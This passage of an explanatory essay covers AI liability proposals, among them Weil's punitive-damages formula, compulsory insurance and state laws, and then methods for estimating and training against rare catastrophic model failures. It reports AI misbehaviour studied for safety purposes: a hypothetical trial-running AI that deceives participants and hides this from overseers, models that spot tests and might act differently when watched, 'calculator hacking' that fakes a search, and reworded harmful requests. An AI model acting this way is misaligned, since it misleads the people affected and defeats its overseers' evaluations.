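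Ramakrishnan thinks Weil is wrong about what counts as negligence. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Releasing a dangerous model could be careless in the same way. Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI developer had argued in its defense that its model's dangerous behavior was impossible to predict or prevent. When a model does something plainly unacceptable, such as encouraging a user to commit suicide, he would let the jury infer negligence from that alone.

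He seems right that courts can treat a release as negligent. But a drug that nobody should take is an easier case than a model that helps millions of people and has a small chance of causing a disaster. His argument also doesn't help victims collect from a bankrupt company.

Weil proposes three changes:

- **Strict liability:** Courts already apply it to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, which remain very risky even when everyone takes care. Weil would extend it to training and releasing AI systems that are hard to predict or control.
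- **Compulsory insurance:** The required cover would increase with a system's dangerous capabilities. A developer that couldn't afford a policy, or raise enough money to insure itself, couldn't release the system.
- **Punitive damages:** When a system does a smaller harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, the developer would pay for the catastrophic risk too.

The third change is the most unusual. In an example from Weil (2024), *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, an AI system runs a trial of a risky drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces participants and hides this from the people in charge. The drug injures 100 participants, causing each $100,000 of harm. The jury finds that releasing the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, which is an expected loss of $2 billion. That sum is divided among the 100 participants,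 so each receives $20 million in punitive damages as well as $100,000 for their injuries.

### Working the formula

Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (2024) gives a general formula for one plaintiff's punitive award, S:

$$S = N \times \frac{C_P}{C_T} \times \frac{E_P}{E_A}.$$

- **N** is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate, here $2 billion.
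- **C_P** is the plaintiff's own compensation, here $100,000.
- **C_T** is the total harm that the developer can be expected to compensate, here $10 million.
- **E_P** measures how far preventing this plaintiff's kind of injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the catastrophic risk, it is 1. If they reduce the catastrophic risk by only 10%, it is 0.2.
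- **E_A** is the average of that measure over all the compensable injuries.

If every participant suffered the same kind of injury, the last fraction is 1 and the award is $2 billion × 1/100, or $20 million.

Now suppose the system deceived only 50 of the participants, and the other 50 received a wrong dose because of a typing error. Preventing deception would greatly reduce the catastrophic risk, so let E_P be 0.9 for the first group. Preventing typing errors would reduce it only a little, so let E_P be 0.1 for the second. The average is 0.5. Each deceived participant receives $36 million, and each victim of the typing error receives $4 million. The total is still $2 billion, but most of it is now paid for the deception, which is the failure that could have led to a catastrophe.

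The damages depend heavily on whether C_T is the harm a developer could expect before releasing the system or the harm the system actually did. Weil defines it as expected harm but then suggests estimating it from the actual harm. Suppose the drug trial had only a 10% chance of going wrong. If the jury uses the actual harm of $10 million, the developer has a 10% chance of paying $2 billion, so it expects to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk. Using the expected harm of $1 million corrects this but raises the award to $200 million per participant, or $20 billion in total. A developer worth $1 billion couldn't pay either total, so it would be judgment-proof for the punitive damages as well.

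The awards would be larger still for extinction. Weil would charge a millionth of the value of human extinction for a one-in-a-million chance of it. In AXRP's interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, the host says US regulators value a life at about $10 million. Eight billion lives would be worth $80 quadrillion, and a millionth of that is $80 billion, without counting future generations. The result depends on a price for everyone on Earth that nobody can establish, as it did with the colliders.

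Weil would estimate N from safety tests. For each route to a catastrophe, evaluators would estimate whether the system could take it, and then whether it would. The estimate should reflect what the developer knew or should have known when it released the system. He argues that a jury wouldn't need to be exact, because developers respond to what they expect to pay, and random errors in both directions roughly cancel out.

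He accepts that current law is an obstacle. Punitive damages usually require malice or recklessness, and courts have been reluctant to award a high multiple of the compensation. In the drug trial, the multiple is 200. No court has based punitive damages on a catastrophe that didn't happen, so he thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to make the change.

### Too few warnings

Weil's scheme charges developers for catastrophic risks only if smaller accidents happen first. He admits that it won't work well if developers expect few of these "warning shots". One reader of his proposal added that a very powerful system might let its owner take control of events before the courts finished the case.

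Developers could also try to prevent the warnings without making a catastrophe less likely. The formula partly guards against this. Suppose a software patch halves the chance of a bad drug trial from 10% to 5% but leaves the catastrophic risk unchanged. Expected compensable harm falls to $500,000, so each participant's punitive award doubles to $400 million, and the developer still expects to pay $2 billion in punitive damages.

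But if the patch prevents *every* small accident, nobody sues and the punitive damages disappear, although the catastrophic risk is unchanged. A patch that prevents nearly all of them also helps the developer, because the rare award becomes too large for it to pay. Weil proposes giving heavy weight to E_P, which reduces awards for injuries that developers could prevent without making a catastrophe less likely. This directs developers' effort better when small accidents happen, but if none happen, there are still no lawsuits.

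Compulsory insurance should help, because the developer pays a premium from the day it releases the system. The insurer is also likely to be more cautious than an optimistic developer. But insurers charge for the claims they expect to pay. If they expect few smaller accidents before a catastrophe, and the policy limit caps what they would pay for the catastrophe itself, the premium could be low even for a very dangerous system.

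### Lawsuits or regulation?

Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, consider what lawsuits can do before and after governments regulate AI. As Weil summarizes their view, tort law should mostly fill gaps until there is meaningful regulation. They doubt it can deal with very large harms and worry that strict liability would hold back innovation. They also point out that legal doctrine changes slowly and that a reckless developer may ignore the threat of a lawsuit.

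Weil replies that regulators must also estimate the risk, and must do it before anyone has seen how a system fails. They also know less about the technology than the companies they regulate. A rule can require an established safety practice, but strict liability also gives developers a reason to look for new ones. If AI has benefits that its developers can't charge for, Weil would rather subsidize those benefits than excuse developers from paying for harm. Legislatures could answer the complaint about slow courts by settling the liability rules in advance.

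He does see a place for regulation. Developers may be unable to keep foreign governments from stealing their models, whatever the liability rules. Some harms are also impossible to trace. Nobody could plausibly hold one company liable for publishing a model if competitors learned from it and a third company then rushed out something dangerous.

Ramakrishnan more recently objected that liability discourages developers from studying their own risks, as Viscusi's experiment on punitive damages also suggested. A worrying test result can help a plaintiff prove what caused an injury. Discouraging this research matters more in AI than in most industries because so much of the expertise is inside the companies. Strict liability could even encourage riskier releases. If a developer lets anyone download a model, victims of a cyberattack may be unable to show which model the attacker used, whereas a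 model available only through the developer's servers can leave a record. Under negligence, a careless decision about how to release a model can at least count against the developer.

He also warns that a company facing a ruinous judgment may take greater risks. It will lose everything if it does nothing, so racing to release a more powerful system may be its best chance of earning enough to survive.

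He suggests extra damages for developers that fail to investigate harms or hire independent auditors. After a catastrophe, directors who had not hired auditors could be personally liable. He doubts these measures would be enough, and concludes that independent parties need legal power to check developers' safety work before anything goes wrong. In September 2024 he wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that detailed regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged, but by 2026 he thought they were emerging.

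In practice, Weil and his critics disagree less than they seem to, because a rule that nobody may release a system without insurance is a form of advance approval. Weil calls it "a bit of a hybrid". They disagree mainly about whether an insurer or a public authority should decide if a system can be released. For a harm that would bankrupt everyone involved, the public authority seems the better choice, because an insurer has no financial reason to care about losses beyond its policy limit.

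### The nuclear bargain

The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires operators to buy insurance and limits their liability. If the damage from an accident exceeds one plant's insurance, the other operators have to contribute, up to a limit. The public in effect bears the rest. Weil reports that van der Merwe and colleagues suggest the Act as a possible model for AI.

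Pooling makes it more likely that victims receive something, but a cap weakens the incentive to take care. If the law capped liability at $1 billion, the $100 billion firm in the first table would face the same costs as the smaller firm and, under strict liability, would cut its safety spending from $8 million to $4 million. Sharing the cost of an accident could weaken the incentive further, though it would also give the companies a reason to watch one another.

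Nuclear operators must also follow strict safety rules, which can make up for the weaker incentive. Weil argues that this doesn't carry over to AI, because regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe but nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI systems safe. He thinks the nuclear model suits AI only if the main purpose of liability is to compensate victims rather than prevent catastrophes.

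### The law and the insurance market in 2026

Two states now have laws aimed at catastrophic harm from frontier models, the most advanced AI models. Ramakrishnan explains that California's SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act) and New York's RAISE Act (the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) both require developers to adopt safety frameworks and report incidents. California's definition of catastrophic risk covers a model carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. New York's definition of critical harm covers a model independently doing something that the state's penal law treats as a crime.

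California's law also contains a finding that safety will partly depend on developers taking care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". That is close to Hand's idea, but the finding only explains the law's purpose and doesn't say how much care is enough. The safety frameworks may have more effect in court, because a developer that wrote down a precaution and then skipped it would have trouble arguing that the precaution was unreasonable. Another California statute, AB 316, bars the defense that the AI acted autonomously.

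Ramakrishnan still calls advance regulation of frontier AI "anemic" and says ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to its developers. Courts have had few chances to say what reasonable care requires. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle *Garcia*, the lawsuit over a teenager's suicide. In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) argue that different uses and harms call for different rules, including negligence, strict liability and new legislation.

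The Future of Life Institute's model bill, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (July 2026), would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. The institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, argues that a single failure could do more damage than any victim or insurer could absorb. But a developer probably couldn't absorb it either, and strict liability gives a company too little reason to take care if it can't pay for all the harm it might cause.

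Private insurance is far too small to cover such losses. In the 2024 AXRP interview, Weil said that policies tended to stop at around $10 billion. At $10 million a life, that limit would cover about 1,000 deaths. A $1 trillion catastrophe would be a hundred times the limit.

Insurers also lack the information to set a price. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) points out that a drug insurer knows what liver damage looks like and needs to estimate only how often a drug causes it. With frontier AI, nobody can list everything that might go wrong. The paper proposes that one team write detailed disaster scenarios while separate underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each.

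Their model is an exercise that the US government sets for terrorism insurers. It describes a car bomb that spreads radioactive cesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta, and even specifies the wind direction. Each insurer then estimates what it would lose. Similar scenarios could help AI insurers decide how much cover to sell and what precautions to demand, but the insurers still couldn't price a disaster that nobody had thought to describe.

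## Why does training on average loss miss rare catastrophes, and what can replace it?

Insurers can't price a disaster that nobody has thought of, and developers have similar trouble with a failure that never turns up in their data. Suppose a chatbot gives a catastrophic answer to one query in a million. If its developer tries 100,000 test queries, the chance of seeing no catastrophic answers is

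$$(1 - 10^{-6})^{100{,}000} \approx 0.905.$$

The test finds no catastrophic answers about nine times in ten, but the chatbot will give about 1,000 of them if people then send it a billion queries.

If n independent tests produce no failures, the developer can still be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For 100,000 tests, that limit is about 3 in 100,000, which would allow about 30,000 failures in a billion queries. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about 3 million tests without a failure.

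Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that when a failure's probability is well below 1/n, the average over n samples is almost always zero. That average can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. But under the Hand formula, a $1 quadrillion loss would justify a $100,000 precaution at 10⁻¹⁰ and practically nothing at 10⁻²⁰.

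Training has the same problem. A failure missing from the training examples adds nothing to the average loss, so no training step acts on it directly. The model may still avoid the failure, because what it learns from other examples often carries over, but a low average loss doesn't guarantee that it will.

Even a catastrophe that appears in the data may add no more to the loss than an ordinary mistake. Suppose the developer scores each answer as 0 if it is acceptable and 1 if it isn't. One version of the chatbot gets 100 dates wrong in 100,000 answers. Another gets 50 dates wrong in the same number of answers but also tells one patient to take a fatal dose. The average loss is 0.00100 for the first version and 0.00051 for the second, so training would favor the version that gave the fatal advice.

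Developers usually deal with a newly discovered mistake by collecting examples of it and retraining the model. This works well for errors such as wrong dates, but it doesn't help after a mistake that has killed everyone or left the developer unable to change the system.

### When averages are enough

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what people want), divides the alignment problem into low-stakes situations and handling catastrophes. In *Low stakes alignment*, he calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, so that they care only about average behavior over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain.

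He also gives a formal version. Let ρ be the most that any single decision can cost, k the number of decisions that pass before retraining takes account of new data, and T the total number of decisions. The goal is for the system's total shortfall, compared with a system that always acts as people want, to be no more than about

$$\rho k \sqrt{T},$$

ignoring a constant factor. If a bad decision costs at most $1 and retraining lags by 100 decisions, the limit after 100 million decisions is $1 million, or one cent per decision. After 10 billion decisions it is $10 million, or a tenth of a cent each. The average shortfall keeps falling because the system keeps learning from its mistakes. But if one decision could cost $1 trillion, the limit after 100 million decisions would be $1 quintillion, which is no reassurance at all.

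When the stakes are low, the developer doesn't have to anticipate every strange situation. The system may do badly when conditions change, but retraining on the new data corrects it before the losses add up. Mathematicians can prove limits on these losses when the loss function is bowl-shaped. They generally can't for neural networks, though Christiano thinks it reasonable to expect something similar in practice.

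Most harbor accidents meet this condition, because a barge owner who loses one barge can hire an attendant for the others. AI meets it only if no system can quickly corrupt its own training or seize control of resources from people. Christiano doesn't consider even low-stakes situations safe. If people can't understand what AI systems are doing, things could get worse through thousands of small changes, none of which looks alarming. His argument that average loss is enough holds only if the loss function measures the right thing.

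Christiano's *Learning with catastrophes* (2016) defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that people won't accept it even once. His example is a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 miles an hour in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. He measures a system by the probability that it causes a catastrophe and, separately, by the reward it earns if it doesn't. If a single average combined the two, enough good driving could offset the harm to the pedestrian. The aim is for the system to do as well as the best policy that never makes a catastrophic decision.

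In Christiano's scheme, a judge labels an episode catastrophic only if the system made a terrible decision and its observations were plausible ones that people could expect it to handle. This is closer to negligence than to strict liability, since a terrible outcome isn't enough. According to a reply posted under the essay, if the judge looked only at outcomes, a sufficiently hostile environment could produce a catastrophe whatever the system did, so no policy would ever pass. The judge could be a human reviewer for weak systems, but Christiano proposes people working with AI for powerful ones, whose harmful actions might look innocent.

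The judge can label imaginary episodes too, so training can start before the system does anything in the real world. In principle, a developer could search every possible situation for catastrophes, add each one to the training data with a penalty, and repeat until none were left. That would take far too long, so Christiano suggests approximating the search with an adversary, a second model that learns to find situations in which the first one fails. He sees serious problems with this form of adversarial training and doesn't think it can work alone, because an adversary may miss a situation that later occurs.

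*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* adopts a similar idea from Christiano, that a model is good enough if it always behaves acceptably and earns a high reward on average. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022) describes an early attempt to apply adversarial training to a language model. The researchers built a filter to block text in which someone gets injured, then had people search for injuries it missed, with a software tool to help them.

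### Searching for rare failures

In an earlier experiment, *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues measured how much work a good search can save. They trained simulated humanoids to stand without falling and simulated cars to drive without hitting a wall. Training a humanoid took just under 300,000 attempts, and afterwards a typical one fell about once in 110,000 attempts. A developer testing it at random would need more than 300,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall. A developer who ran only 30,000 would probably see none and might conclude that the humanoid never fell.

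Earlier versions of each humanoid had fallen much more often. The researchers used those falls to train a predictor of which starting positions were dangerous, then tested the finished humanoid in the positions it rated most dangerous. In the median case, they found a fall after 33 attempts instead of 110,000, and a car crash after 5 drives instead of 1,000. Finding a fall took 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor, instead of 77 hours.

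These tests deliberately use dangerous positions, so they don't directly give the probability of a fall. The researchers corrected for this with importance sampling. If the search makes a position 1,000 times as common as normal, a fall from it counts as a thousandth of a fall. They needed 15,000 attempts instead of 510,000 to get within a factor of three of the humanoid's true failure rate 95% of the time. The method relies on the finished system failing in roughly the same ways as its earlier versions. If training removed the old failures and introduced a new kind, the predictor might direct the search to the wrong positions.

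### Forecasting what a language model will do

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it can refuse a request thousands of times and then comply. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small models without trying to trick them. One model, Llama-3.1-8B, complied with 1.6% of the requests when it always chose its most likely next word. When the researchers drew 10,000 random answers to each request, it complied at least once with 74% of the requests.

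To estimate these probabilities from fewer samples, they made an unsafe version of each model by altering its internal activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. They then sampled answers from the unsafe version and used importance sampling to correct for the change. Suppose a harmful answer has a probability of 1 in 10,000 in the original model and 1 in 10 in the unsafe one. Among 500 answers from the unsafe model, about 50 are harmful. Counting each as a thousandth of a harmful answer gives an estimate of 0.05/500, or 1 in 10,000. In their experiments, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing.

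Small changes in wording made a surprisingly large difference to the estimated chance of a harmful answer. When the model Phi-4 was asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, that chance was about one in a million. A reworded request with the same meaning raised it to 19%. A very low failure rate on one wording is therefore weak evidence about how the model will answer the public.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict the worst query in a large deployment from a small test. For each test query, they measured the probability of a particular harmful output, even if the model never produced it. They found that the highest of these probabilities rises in a regular way with the number of queries. In their formula, the logarithm of the highest probability shrinks toward zero by the same factor each time the number of queries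 increases tenfold. The invented figures below illustrate this with the logarithm halving at each step.

| Number of queries | Highest probability of the harmful output | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 | Forecast |

The forecast suggests that someone will eventually find a query that produces the harmful output one time in ten. A developer who saw only the measured rows might think the model was safe.

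The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure, compared with 72% across all test sizes. They never forecast more than three orders of magnitude ahead. They also drew the test queries and the later ones from the same source, whereas real attackers change their requests when the old ones stop working.

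Underestimating the probability of a catastrophe by a factor of ten is usually worse than overestimating it by the same factor. An estimate that is too low may lead the developer to omit a precaution worth far more than it costs, while one that is too high wastes at most the cost of the precaution. The scoring rule that Wu and Hilton used likewise gives a penalty of 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. But it gives an infinite penalty to an estimate of exactly zero, which is what a search produces when it finds nothing.

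*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) proposes a score that stays finite when the estimate is zero and lets the user set how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. It also introduces an estimator that breaks a rare event into a chain of likelier steps. For example, six steps with a one-in-ten chance each make an event with a one-in-a-million chance. In tests on small models, this estimator usually did best when errors in both directions counted about equally, but an older method that tends to overestimate could beat it when underestimates counted for much more. For a catastrophe, a developer would probably want the older method's bias toward overestimating.

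A developer who can estimate the probability of a disastrous output can also train the model to lower that estimate. Wu and Hilton explain that when the estimate comes from searching for inputs that trigger the output, training this way amounts to adversarial training. They also tried methods that extrapolate from the model's internal activations without having to find such an input. The search methods were more accurate on models with one to four layers and outputs with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000.

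Some failures might still require the extrapolating methods. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, which turns an input into a scrambled code. Finding an input that produces a particular code is practically impossible, but the probability of that code is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), from the Alignment Research Center, calculates the expected loss of some simple neural networks without running them on samples. It suggests that further work could make training much more efficient when rare events dominate the loss. So far the method applies to untrained networks with random parameters.

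*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) tests forecasts of a new model's misbehavior against real use. The researchers took conversations that users had with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. They then counted how often it misbehaved. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases and tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior.

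When the rate of a misbehavior changed by at least half between releases, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. Its worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. Overall, its forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming each rate would stay the same.

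Williams and colleagues also acknowledge that a simulation can miss rare failures. If a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million has only about a 10% chance of including it. They suggest including more of the risky conversations and then correcting the estimate for the oversampling. This wouldn't help if the failure depended on a new ability that nobody had used in the old conversations.

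### Failures that a system chooses

The probability that a barge breaks loose depends on the wind, the lines and the tugs, not on any decision by the barge to act differently when the bargee is ashore. An advanced AI system, however, might behave well in tests and badly when it has an opportunity to gain something, in which case its failure rate in tests would be a poor guide to its failure rate in use.

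Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, compare assessing AI risk with assessing a power grid. Engineers list the grid's generators, lines and breakers, estimate how often each fails, and combine the rates. A neural network has no such list of separate parts, and an AI system may discover and exploit ways of failing that nobody had considered. Its failure rate can also change as developers retrain it or release new versions. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend estimating probabilities in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and recording the assumptions behind them.

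Evidence suggests that models can tell tests from real use. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of conversations and tasks and asked it which were tests. It labeled 98.9% to 100% of the records from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of those from real use. Obvious clues, such as exam-style questions, seem to explain most of the difference.

Recognizing tests could greatly lower a system's measured failure rate. A system might misbehave in one of every 1,000 situations it takes for real use, and never in those it takes for tests. If it recognized 98.9% of tests, it would misbehave in only about one test in 91,000. If it recognized all of them, it would pass every test, however many the developer ran. Williams and colleagues didn't find GPT-5.2 doing this, and a system can recognize a test without changing its behavior. But the usual calculation of confidence from clean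 tests assumes that testing doesn't change the behavior.

More realistic tests should help. In the simulated conversations, GPT-5.2 showed signs of thinking it was being tested at rates within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. Simulation is harder for models that edit files or send messages, because letting an untested model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the responses of those systems. When they gave the imitating model enough information about the original work, a model trying to tell real records from simulated ones did no better than chance.

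A system that waited for a rare opportunity could pass a realistic test that didn't include one. Wu and Hilton suggest using a distribution of test inputs wide enough to give some probability to anything the system might meet, then estimating the chance of a catastrophe over that distribution. That chance would be tiny for almost any system, so the method needs much better estimators than the current ones.

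### Other goals for training

A developer who doesn't want to rely on average loss can train a model to minimize something else. The main alternatives are easiest to explain with a loss ℓ that varies from case to case.

**Conditional value at risk** is the average loss in the worst cases. If β is the share of cases that count as the worst, such as 1%, it is

$$\text{CVaR}_\beta = \min_t \left\{ t + \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max(\ell - t,\, 0)\right] \right\}.$$

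The best value of t is the loss that separates the worst β share of cases from the rest. The formula gives the ordinary average when β is 100% and approaches the worst possible loss as β approaches zero. Training on it focuses only on cases where the model does badly.

**Constrained optimization** minimizes the average loss subject to a limit on something else. For example, the probability of a catastrophe must not exceed δ:

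$$\min_h \mathbb{E}[\ell(h)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(\text{catastrophe}) \le \delta.$$

Christiano's goal, the best policy that never makes a catastrophic decision, corresponds to a limit of δ = 0. With a limit, nobody has to assign a numerical loss to the catastrophe, but someone still has to define it and choose δ.

A limit on harm and a weight on harm can lead to the same result. In the earlier medical chatbot example, a weight of 9 on harm stopped training at a caution level of 0.9, where the harm was 0.01, and a limit of 0.01 would have done the same. If each level of caution reduced usefulness by twice as much, training with the same weight would stop at about 0.82, and the harm would more than triple, to 0.033. With the limit, caution would stay at 0.9 and users would lose more usefulness.

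**Worst-group training** divides cases into groups and minimizes the average loss of whichever group does worst. For example, a chatbot's questions might be divided into those about homework, which make up 99% of the total, and those about medicines, which make up 1%.

| | Homework errors | Medicine errors | Average error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1% | 20% | 1.19% |
| Model B | 1.5% | 5% | 1.535% |

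Ordinary training selects Model A, while worst-group training selects Model B. Worst-group training requires somebody to choose the groups beforehand, and it still averages the loss within each group, so a fatal answer to one medicine question in a million would hardly affect either model's score.

**Minimax training** minimizes the largest loss over a stated set of cases, which makes it the training version of a worst-case standard:

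$$\min_h \max_{x \in S} \ell(h, x).$$

Here S is the set of inputs the model must handle. The set is usually too large to check completely, so developers rely on adversarial training to search for bad cases. Wu and Hilton note that defending a model against one kind of search often gives little protection against another.

### One choice under each rule

Suppose a developer can spend $1 million on a safety check that removes all the risk. Without the check, there is a one-in-10,000 chance of a $5 billion loss.

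| Rule | Run the check | Skip the check | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1 | 0.5 | Skip it |
| Mean of the worst 50% | 1 | 1 | Tie |
| Mean of the worst 1% | 1 | 50 | Run it |
| Worst case | 1 | 5,000 | Run it |
| Chance of disaster at most 1 in 1,000 | Allowed | Allowed | Skip it, because the average is lower |
| Chance of disaster at most 1 in 100,000 | Allowed | Not allowed | Run it |

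The average gives the same answer as the Hand formula, since B is 1 and PL is 0.5. The mean loss over the worst 1% of cases is 50, because the disaster loses 5,000 but makes up only one hundredth of those cases, and the rest lose nothing.

For a rare disaster like this one, averaging over the worst 1% has the same effect as multiplying PL by 100. It is therefore a stricter version of the gross disproportion test in English law, with the choice of β replacing that of k. The developer could still skip the check if the disaster were rare enough. If the chance of losing 5,000 were one in a million, the mean of the worst 1% would be only 0.5.

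Worst-group training could favor either running the check or skipping it. If the risk falls evenly on everyone, each group's average loss is 0.5 and skipping the check looks better. But if the one person in 10,000 who loses 5,000 belongs to a group the developer can identify in advance, and everyone else in that group also loses 5,000, the group's average loss is 5,000 and the check is clearly worth it.

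All of these rules still need data. A disaster missing from 100,000 examples is also missing from the worst 1% of them and from every group. A developer who limits its probability still has to estimate that probability. Minimax training doesn't need probabilities, but the disaster has to be in the set S, and the search has to find it.

### When every option has the same worst case

The check in the example removed the risk completely, which is why the worst-case rule, minimax, could select it. Suppose instead that the developer must choose between a design with a one-in-ten chance of losing 5,000 and one with a one-in-a-billion chance of the same loss. The worst case is 5,000 for both, so minimax ranks them equally. If the safer design costs 1 more, minimax selects the dangerous one, because its worst total is 5,000 instead of 5,001.

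This could easily happen with language models. With ordinary random sampling, a model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any sequence of words, including the most harmful one. If the rule considers every answer a model could give, the safest model and the most dangerous one have the same worst case. The models in the experiments by Angell and colleagues differed in how often they gave harmful answers, and a strict worst-case rule ignores that difference.

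A developer can get around this by narrowing the set of cases, for example by considering only each model's most likely answer to each question. The result then depends on which cases the developer leaves out. If the two designs have equally bad worst cases, the developer can instead compare how likely those cases are. This ranks the designs sensibly, but it requires the probabilities that the worst-case rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

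### Would an accurate price for harm repair the average?

A defender of averages can reply, as with extinction, that if skipping the check seems reckless, L must be too low. If L is 50,000, the average loss from skipping the check is 5, so minimizing average loss means doing the check. The same is true for any L above 10,000, the value at which B/L equals the probability.

If recommending a fatal dose had a loss of 1 million instead of 1, training would no longer favor the version of the chatbot that did so, even though it got fewer dates wrong.

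Giving accidents a large weight in the average loss doesn't solve the sampling problem. Uesato and colleagues imagine a self-driving car company that decides one accident outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. By that weighting, the car should stay off the road if it causes more than one accident per 100 million miles. But the company would have to drive the car at least 100 million miles to be reasonably confident that it was safe enough. For 95% confidence, it would need about 300 million miles without an accident.

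Assigning a large loss to accidents also makes the measured average loss vary widely between tests. Suppose each mile has a benefit of 1, an accident has a loss of 100 million, and accidents happen once per 100 million miles. The true average loss is then 1 per mile, equal to the benefit. A test of a million miles has a 99% chance of no accidents and a measured loss of zero, and about a 1% chance of one accident and a measured loss of 100 per mile. The average over many such tests would be right, but hardly any single test would come close. Training on data like these would usually give accidents no weight and occasionally give one too much.

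Importance sampling can reduce this problem for failures that a search can find, as it did for the humanoids. It is less useful if the system behaves differently during the search. If the measured failure rate is then zero, raising L doesn't help, because the expected loss is zero for any finite L.

If nobody can credibly say how large the harm could be, there may be no accurate L to use. The developer could then set a limit on the probability of a catastrophe without estimating the loss it would cause. But someone would still have to show that the system met the limit. For the car, a limit of one accident in 100 million miles would require the same 300 million miles of testing.
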